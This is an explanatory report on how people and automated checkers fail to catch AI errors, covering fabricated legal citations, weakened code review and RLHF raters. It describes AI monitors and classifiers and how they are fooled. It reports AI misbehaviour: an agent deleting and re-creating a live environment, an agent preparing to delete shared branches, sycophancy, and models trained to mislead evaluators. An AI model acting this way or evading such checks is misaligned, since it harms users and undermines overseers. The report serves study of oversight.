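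On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes Smith's objection that Wingate had "merely excised" the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Smith also found serious legal errors unrelated to the invented facts, so the false material wasn't the only reason for the outcome. One of his two colleagues joined the full opinion, and the other agreed only with its final paragraph, which contained the ruling.

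Neals and Wingate removed their faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them in future cases. This was a sensible way to stop the errors from spreading, but it also made them hard to examine. Smith wrote that his court was "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of Wingate's original order to a later filing. Keeping a clearly marked copy on the docket would have prevented most of the confusion and preserved the evidence.

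An Oklahoma judge had even fewer people to check his work because he was both the author and the last reviewer. The law firm newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (Dechert, 2026) reports that he told a state investigator he had used ChatGPT for research and drafted an order citing two cases that don't exist.

### What the count measures

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases when he updated it on 10 October 2026, and 1,492 of them (68%) were in the United States. These figures come from Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor that checked the page two days later. The database had listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, so it grew by about five a day. Ochsner reported a similar rate for December 2025, five or six a day, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

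An entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin also includes some rulings by judges who were accused of using AI, even though the accusations weren't confirmed. He leaves out accusations that the court didn't address and false citations that have nothing to do with AI.

The database therefore counts errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about. It can't show how many fabrications went unnoticed. It also can't show what share of filings contain one, because nobody knows how many lawyers and litigants used AI without incident. More entries could mean more errors, better detection or judges who are more willing to mention the problem. The database also depends partly on volunteers sending in cases, so it probably over-represents countries where lawyers know about it.

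Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. People representing themselves were responsible for 60% of the US cases. They are the least likely to have a paid legal database or to know that a chatbot can invent a case.

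The trend is uncertain. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research that found the number worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true, since the first quarter may have been unusually high. The counts for recent quarters may also be too low, because researchers often learn of decisions late. The database has grown steadily, but some of the cases it adds are old, so its growth doesn't show whether new cases are becoming more frequent.

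### An easy check that people skip

Looking up an invented case almost always reveals that it doesn't exist, so reviewers catch roughly the share of invented citations that they look up. Searching also rarely leads them to reject a real case, which will normally turn up unless the citation has a typing error or the decision is unpublished. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who distrusted the AI could easily reject a right answer, whereas a lawyer who distrusts a citation loses only the time it takes to search.

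If each search takes two minutes, checking Lynch's 15 appeal citations would have taken half an hour. Seven of the 15 cases didn't exist, so checking three at random would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one of the seven. Sampling is much less useful when only one citation is false. In an order that cites 30 cases, checking three at random would find the false one only 10% of the time.

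The lawyer has to spend the half hour checking, but Shahid was the one who had to appeal. The lawyer also expects most citations to be genuine, may be close to a deadline, and has read a fluent argument that makes the conclusion seem settled. The experiments with invented advice found that an AI's answer can raise people's confidence even when it makes them less accurate. Each search that finds a real case also makes the next search seem less necessary, much as a run of images with nothing to find does.

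### Real cases that don't support the point

Looking up a citation is a much less effective check when the case is real, because the search succeeds. Lynch cited *Brown v. Tomlinson*, a real 1980 decision, for the rule that appeals courts defer to the trial court if there is no transcript. The decision doesn't mention transcripts. This error is especially hard to catch because the rule is roughly correct, as Watkins's opinion confirms, so a judge who knew the rule would have had little reason to open the case.

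False quotations are somewhat easier to catch than misleading summaries, since a reviewer who has opened the case can search it for the exact words. To catch a misleading summary, the reviewer must read and understand the decision, and lawyers can honestly disagree about what a decision stands for. Reviewers are therefore likely to have a lower catch rate and a higher false override rate for misleading summaries than for invented cases.

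Experienced government lawyers make these errors too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over military health coverage for a medicine, a federal prosecutor's office filed a response with fabricated quotations and wrong accounts of what courts had decided. One of the cases it misused was a real 2009 decision about coal-mining permits. The plaintiff noticed the errors, and the court confirmed them. Elrod (2026), writing in February for the federal appeals court that later took Wingate's case away from him, addressed a brief containing quotations and claims that the cited decisions didn't support.

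Misdescriptions and false quotations make up 46% of the errors in LawDistrict's breakdown. Their true share is probably higher, because invented cases are much easier to find. If courts get good at detecting invented cases automatically, most of the remaining errors will be the ones that take longest to check.

### Research tools that search before they answer

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search a collection of real legal documents and then have a language model write an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This should make invented cases less common because the model is given real ones, but the model can still misdescribe a case or use one that doesn't answer the question.

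In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools of this kind and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. At the lower rate, a lawyer who used ten answers would have an 84% chance of getting at least one with a hallucination, assuming the errors were independent. Current tools may do better in practice, because vendors have had time to improve them and the test questions may have been harder than the ones lawyers usually ask.

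These rates are lower than the 75% in the study that Watkins cited, but that study tested ChatGPT 3.5 and other models that were out of date by 2025. It also used different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone. The Straits Times reports that specialised tools appear more reliable in Charlotin's data as well. This is weaker evidence than a test, because far more people may be using ordinary chatbots.

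A lawyer who knows that a tool searches real documents may also check its output less. If the tool's citations always lead to real cases, a quick search that would catch a chatbot's invented cases will find nothing wrong.

### Sanctions, rules and automatic checks

Courts have mostly responded by punishing the person who filed the document. LawDistrict counts more than $1.15 million in monetary sanctions, which would average about $1,000 per case across the roughly 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Penalties for similar errors have ranged from a warning to a suspension. The Louisiana lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course, but the judge still granted part of his motion. Charlotin notes that lawyers sometimes win despite false citations because they are right about the law.

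Fines of this size don't seem to have solved the problem, but there might have been many more cases without them. Lawyers also can no longer easily claim ignorance. *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), another sanctions ruling, repeats the appeals court's view that a lawyer's duty to verify authorities is the same with or without AI. Penalties are harder to justify for people who can't afford a lawyer, and AI has helped some of them bring a case at all.

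Some court rules require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and others require them to verify their citations. Disclosure warns the judge to be careful but doesn't identify which citation is false. Florida's court rules now require filers to certify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This requirement addresses the error more directly and applies to invented cases from any source. A hurried lawyer can still sign the statement without looking anything up, just as the intern in New Jersey ignored a ban on ChatGPT.

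Software can do the simplest part of the check, which is confirming that a cited case exists. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, and the chambers of Judges Neals and Wingate already had citation-checking tools that use AI. Both judges say their clerks verify the tools' work, but neither gives figures on how many errors the tools catch. A court could run an existence check on every document when it is filed, including the court's own orders, so that an early draft couldn't bypass it. The software would need to compare case names as well as citation numbers, or *Miller v. Miller* might pass because a real Miller case is at one of its two cited locations.

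Wingate's new procedure is harder to evade than a signed promise. A second law clerk must review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, so the judge can see at once if one is missing. The judge can also read the printed case when a citation is real but the description of it seems too convenient.

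## Reviewing code written by AI

Two federal judges' chambers published faulty drafts because nothing stopped an employee from putting them on the docket. Most software teams, by contrast, use a system that blocks a change to a program until it has passed automated tests and, usually, another developer has approved it. AI now writes a large share of these changes, often together with the tests, and other AI systems review many of them.

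### From a proposed change to a running product

A developer, or an AI agent working for one, writes a change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal that shows the old and new lines of code. A server builds the program and runs the tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the expected result for a given input. A reviewer reads the change, may ask for corrections, and approves it. Someone then merges it into the shared code and deploys that code to customers. Later changes rely on it, and their authors assume that it works.

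According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), reviewers struggle most to find out why the author made a change and how the program will behave afterwards. A colleague who wrote the code can usually explain it, but someone who submits an agent's code may know only what they asked for.

An error is easiest to remove before the code is merged. The team can still undo the change afterwards, but if 20 later changes depend on it, undoing it may break all of them.

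### Tests that share the code's mistake

Tests give a reviewer independent evidence only if their expected results come from somewhere other than the code's author. In a hypothetical example, a shop lets customers cancel within 30 days of delivery. A developer asks a model to write the code that decides whether a cancellation is in time, but the model counts the 30 days from the order date. It also writes two tests for an order placed on 1 March, one expecting a cancellation on 31 March to succeed and the other expecting one on 1 April to fail. The code passes both tests because they also count from the order date.

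A customer whose order of 1 March arrived on 10 March can cancel until 9 April. The code will refuse them for the last nine of those days because it counts from the order date instead of the delivery date, yet the pull request shows that every test passed. The tests would have caught a crash or an error in the date arithmetic, but not the wrong starting date, because the model also used that date to work out the expected results. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to compare the code with the shop's terms, and the passing tests make that seem less necessary.

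The error can then spread. Another developer adds an email that tells customers their last day to cancel, using the date from the same code. If someone later corrects the code, the old tests may fail, and an agent told to make all the tests pass could put the mistake back.

Programmers who misread a rule also write tests that repeat the misreading. Whether a person or a model writes the code, someone who knows the terms could first supply a few dated examples, including one with a late delivery. A second model that sees the terms but not the code could write the tests instead, though it may misread an ambiguous term the same way.

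### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to code review when developers use AI tools. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

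| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests labelled as written by AI | almost none | about 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
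| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row gives the paper's headline figure, a 2.09-times increase in the pull requests that developers submitted. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, increased 2.31 times. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate of AI's effect is an increase of 1.46 times, which comes from comparing developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months.

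The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If that share and the growth in volume cover the same months, the company merged about nine times as many changes without human review as before.

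An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, since the reviewer may have read a good change and had nothing to add. Reviewers also didn't approve AI-written code more easily than other code. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Reviewers seem to have had less attention for every change, whoever wrote it.

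He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, because reviewers who looked less closely would merge more pull requests.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Reverting a merged change is a sign that something went wrong. At this company, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. If weaker review had let through many changes that broke the product immediately, reverts should have become more common, because customers and monitoring systems reveal such failures even when reviewers miss them. He and colleagues therefore treat the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

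The revert rate can't show how many errors remain undetected. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of writing a fix. In the invented example below, developers revert half of the errors they find and patch the rest.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Changes with a serious error | 50 | 300 |
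| Errors that someone finds | 20 | 60 |
| Reverts | 10 | 30 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors still in the code | 30 | 240 |

The revert rate has not changed, even though the share of changes with an error has doubled and developers find a smaller share of the errors. It would also have stayed the same if AI had improved the code and developers had become quicker to find the remaining errors.

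The company's other figures are inconclusive. Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. These fixes may have repaired old bugs that nobody had had time for, or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But this comparison leaves out bugs that a colleague fixed or that came to light after those two weeks.

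Experienced developers could re-examine a random sample of merged changes, as in the audits suggested for medical AI. A company would learn more about the quality of its reviews from a few hundred of these changes than from its overall revert rate.

### Evidence from other projects

Studies of the code itself have had mixed results. He et al. cite research in which AI tools sped up open-source projects but caused a lasting increase in code complexity, and other research in which developers had to rewrite agents' code more often. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al. in which developers who extended code written with AI help had no more trouble than those who extended other code. These studies measure how hard code is to maintain, which is related to, but different from, how many defects reviewers miss.

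AI assistance may direct reviewers to the easier problems. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI help reported more minor issues but no more serious ones. If that finding holds, a team that counts review comments could think its reviews had improved when it was catching no more of the serious errors than before.

Other companies show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public work of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with a trace. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted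 changes and 46% for other changes. Some of the other changes probably contain AI-written code too, since developers can use a model without leaving a trace.

In open-source projects, how much scrutiny a change gets depends on who appears to have written it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who had written none of the project's existing code got the least scrutiny. Their changes were merged after about four hours, and about 87% had no outside feedback, compared with a day and 61% for the half of contributors who had written the most code. Some of these projects may have had nobody else available to review.

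Pull requests that an agent submitted on its own, by contrast, almost always got a response. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that four of five agents drew more comments than human authors did. All five agents' changes were merged faster on average, perhaps because developers gave the agents simpler tasks. Reviewers may trust AI-written code more when it is submitted under a person's name rather than an agent's.

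Reviewers now also use AI to understand the code they are reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had done so. An AI summary can save a lot of time on a long change, but a reviewer who reads it instead of the code is judging an explanation, as the laypeople in the skin-diagnosis experiment did, and may have no independent evidence to check it against. Most of these developers know that the tools make mistakes, and 89% reported checking whether AI comments on a pull request were valid.

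### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Coding agents also run commands on the developer's computer. These commands can delete files, upload data or change a live service, and the damage may happen long before anyone reviews a pull request. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each such command. Users accepted 93% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

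A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. A user who studies every command and rejects only those 10 has an approval rate of 99.9%. Another user who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random has a lower rate, 97%, but will usually let all 10 dangerous commands through.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, which shows that they do push back on some things. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

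Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Similarly, people screening baggage scans miss more targets when targets are rare. However, the testers were working on a practice project and might have been more careful with their own files.

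Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, in which a second model decides whether to block each command. This classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The earlier post reports that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

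At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and block 40 harmless ones. It would make more errors than it prevented, but a wrongly blocked command usually just means the agent has to try again, while a dangerous one could destroy a company's data. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for changes to important live systems.

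Both people and the classifier can mistake a command related to a user's request for one the user has authorised. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. Claude prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A delete command looks like what the user asked for, so the user needs to know which copies it affects and whether anyone can restore them. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the command as one the user had agreed to.

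Many users avoid the question altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts.

### Two incidents at Amazon

In December 2025, an Amazon service that shows cloud customers their spending stopped working in one of the company's 39 regions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro fix a problem without intervening. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

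Amazon confirms the interruption but attributes it to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do). It argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users change the setting.

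These accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and overly broad permissions can let it carry that action out. Amazon also reports that no customers contacted it about the interruption, so the harm was probably small. Afterwards, the company began requiring a second engineer's review for access to live systems, which suggests that the existing safeguards had relied too much on one person.

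In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon maintains that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one, which it did not identify, involved AI. In that one, an AI tool drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki page. An engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake affect more of the business than it should have.

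The tool inferred its answer from an old wiki page, and the engineer evidently took it for current guidance. The page might have included a clue to its age, such as the date of its last edit, that the tool left out of its answer. The engineer could have checked the answer against the live system's current settings or with a colleague who worked on the system. Passing tests and careful review of AI-written code wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the AI's contribution was the advice the engineer acted on.

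Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted this reference before the meeting. The press also reported that Amazon was responding with a new rule that would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this rule, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need senior approval. But internal documents reported by CNBC mention adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site, so Amazon may have tightened its checks in some other way.

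A rule of this kind could have helped with the wiki error if the senior engineer knew that the page was out of date. One who consulted the same page, or who had 30 other approvals waiting, would have been unlikely to catch the error. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* warns that such reviewers can end up in a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for taking the blame for failures they had no realistic chance to prevent.

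### Models that review code

People can't keep up with the volume of AI-written code, so companies increasingly have one model check another's work. The reviewing model often also gets the output of a static analyser, an older kind of software that examines code without running it. The analyser might warn, for example, that the code never checks whether a number is negative, or it might report that the check exists, and either result can be wrong.

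Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models notice these mistakes. They used 916 pairs of functions, or sections of a program, written in C or C++. Each pair had a function with a real security flaw and the version after developers had fixed it. The models judged whether each function was vulnerable or safe. Liu and Gao kept the code the same and changed only the analyser's notes, which were absent, true or deliberately false. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

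The false notes were easy to disprove because the model always had the code as independent evidence. According to one note, line 12 checked for a negative number, but that line only ended the function and returned an error code.

False assurances did much more harm than false alarms. One model, deepseek-chat, recognised 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. Two of the models tested later, glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, lost 19 points. False alarms did not make any model significantly less accurate, and deepseek-chat judged the repaired functions correctly more often with them (79%) than with true notes (67%). When a note falsely said that a check was missing, deepseek-chat went to the relevant line and usually found the check, but when a note falsely said that a check was there, it often accepted the claim.

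During ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed a false assurance in only about 28% of its answers, compared with 80% for false alarms. But when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Several remedies resembled those that researchers have tried with people:

| Change | Effect on detection of flawed functions under false assurances |
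|---|---|
| Describe assurances as claims to verify | +18 points at first, +7 (not significant) on new functions |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | No effect |
| Judge the code before seeing the notes | +5 points, not significant |
| Verify each claim in a separate step and show which ones failed | +12 points for deepseek-chat, +6 (not significant) for qwen-plus |

The first row shows the risk of adjusting a model's instructions until its results improve. Liu and Gao chose the best of four presentations using the same functions they used to measure its gain, and most of that gain disappeared on other functions. They therefore settled on the method and hypothesis before testing the separate verification step on 300 new pairs. The step didn't reduce deepseek-chat's accuracy when the notes were true, but it doubled the number of model calls.

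Half of the functions in these tests had a flaw, a far higher share than in ordinary code. Without any notes, deepseek-chat found 45% of the flawed functions and wrongly flagged about 27% of the repaired ones. If 1% of a company's 10,000 functions were flawed and the model performed at the same rates, it would flag 45 flawed functions and about 2,670 sound ones. Developers who investigated these warnings would find a real flaw in about one of every 60, and might soon stop checking them. The models also saw each function without the rest of the program, which probably made some flaws harder to recognise.

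Attackers can exploit a reviewing model's tendency to accept reassurance. Liu and Gao cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who repeatedly refined pull request descriptions until AI reviewers overlooked 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. Another study they cite found that misleading code comments alone had no significant effect, so the danger depends on how much effort the attacker puts in.

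### How much two checkers' errors overlap

In Anthropic's experiment, people and a model judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so the figures can be used to measure how much their errors overlap.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Using both together would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few especially deceptive ones could account for much of the overlap in errors.

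The overlap matters even more when both reviewers are models, because a company can add a second AI reviewer at little cost and may assume that this doubles its protection. Liu and Gao's results give some reason to doubt that assumption. In six of the seven models they tested to confirm their main finding, false assurances had more influence than false alarms, even though the models came from four vendors. A false assurance that misleads one model may well mislead another.

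The more two models' misses overlap, the less a company gains by using both. With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed 36% of 83 flawed functions and qwen-plus missed 13%, according to their published totals. If their errors were independent, about 5% would get past both. If deepseek-chat also missed everything qwen-plus missed, 13% would, and using both would catch no more flaws than using qwen-plus alone. To find out which is closer to the truth, a company would have to give both models the same code with known flaws and count the ones neither finds. It would also need to count false alarms, since qwen-plus missed few flaws partly because it flagged most functions, including most of the repaired ones.

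The information a checker receives also affects the overlap. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous command is fine. Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at recognising dangerous actions when it also received the agent's messages and command results. But without them, if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

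## Human raters who reward wrong answers during model training

A programmer who approves faulty AI-written code lets an error into one product. People who rate a language model's answers during training can do wider damage, because the developer uses their ratings to change the model. If they tend to prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will learn to give that kind of answer more often to everyone who uses it.

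### From a rating to a changed model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. Second, people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their choices train a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to predict how much raters would like it. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

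Developers use a reward model because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. The model also spreads the raters' mistakes, since it applies what it learned from the raters to prompts whose answers nobody has rated. Developers often test a reward model by checking whether it predicts human comparisons that were not in its training data. If the same kind of raters made those comparisons, a reward model that has learned their shared mistake will do better on the test.

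### What a 60% preference does

Suppose that raters see a plain right answer and a persuasive wrong one, and prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Solving this for the difference gives the wrong answer's advantage:

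score difference = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Training then looks for the language model that maximises

average score − *w* × distance from the original model

Here *w* is the penalty weight, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known exact solution to this problem. The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score ÷ *w*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rescaling affects both answers equally, so with a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one grow by a factor of

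e^(ln 1.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58

If the model only ever gives one of these two answers, the effect is as follows.

| Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

A reviewer who approves 60% of wrong outputs lets only that share through, but training amplifies raters' mistakes. If raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, a model that was wrong 10% of the time becomes wrong almost 90% of the time. Training also amplifies good judgement. If raters prefer the right answer 60% of the time, the odds of a wrong answer shrink by a factor of 58, and a 10% error rate falls to about 0.2%.

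The factor of 58 illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate for any commercial model. It assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, which would take unlimited data, and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that no other reward, such as an automatic check for correctness, counts against the wrong answer. The factor also depends heavily on the penalty weight, and doubling that weight to 0.2 cuts the factor to 7.6.

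Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models score wrong answers higher than correct ones. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts. For each question in which a user suggested something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

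They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward model score. Having more answers to choose from made sycophancy less common on most of the questions, but more common on the large minority where agreement scored higher.

### How reliable the ratings are

Raters may have no real preference between two routine answers, so their choice can depend on whatever they happened to notice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of ratings, received ratings across the entire scale.

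In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an account of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

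Nobody swaps answers like this in ordinary rating work, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how many ratings are wrong. But the experiment does suggest that a written reason is poor evidence of careful judgement. Developers have more reason to worry that participants agreed with the existing ratings in a public dataset only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%.

Wu also deliberately reversed some comparisons before training reward models on them. With 10% reversed, a small reward model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Yet reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. For a larger reward model, halving the gap required reversing about 33%. Reversing the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers were closest did far more damage than reversing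 the clearest 30%. Raters probably also make most of their real mistakes on close comparisons.

Even large errors in training data can go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release, and correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Testing whether training makes errors harder to catch

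*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether a standard form of this training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the text and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

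The two versions of the question-answering model used different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on visitors' votes on a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, an automatic check stood in for a hurried human and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
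|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Votes on chatbot answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after the models were trained, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' judgments after training were less accurate than random guessing. Those judging texts used the full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they weren't trying less hard.

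The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming models wrote code that was harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. Evaluators therefore relied more on running a few tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

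### The dispute over Wen's experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the set-up produced much of this effect. They found that the code cut the texts so short during training that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it had no independent evidence of which answer was right and could reward only how an argument sounded.

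Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version based on chatbot votes, using a newer language model that could reason step by step. They gave the full text to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the texts again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning also seems to have mattered.

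Their check covered only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. For programming, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect there. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

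*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

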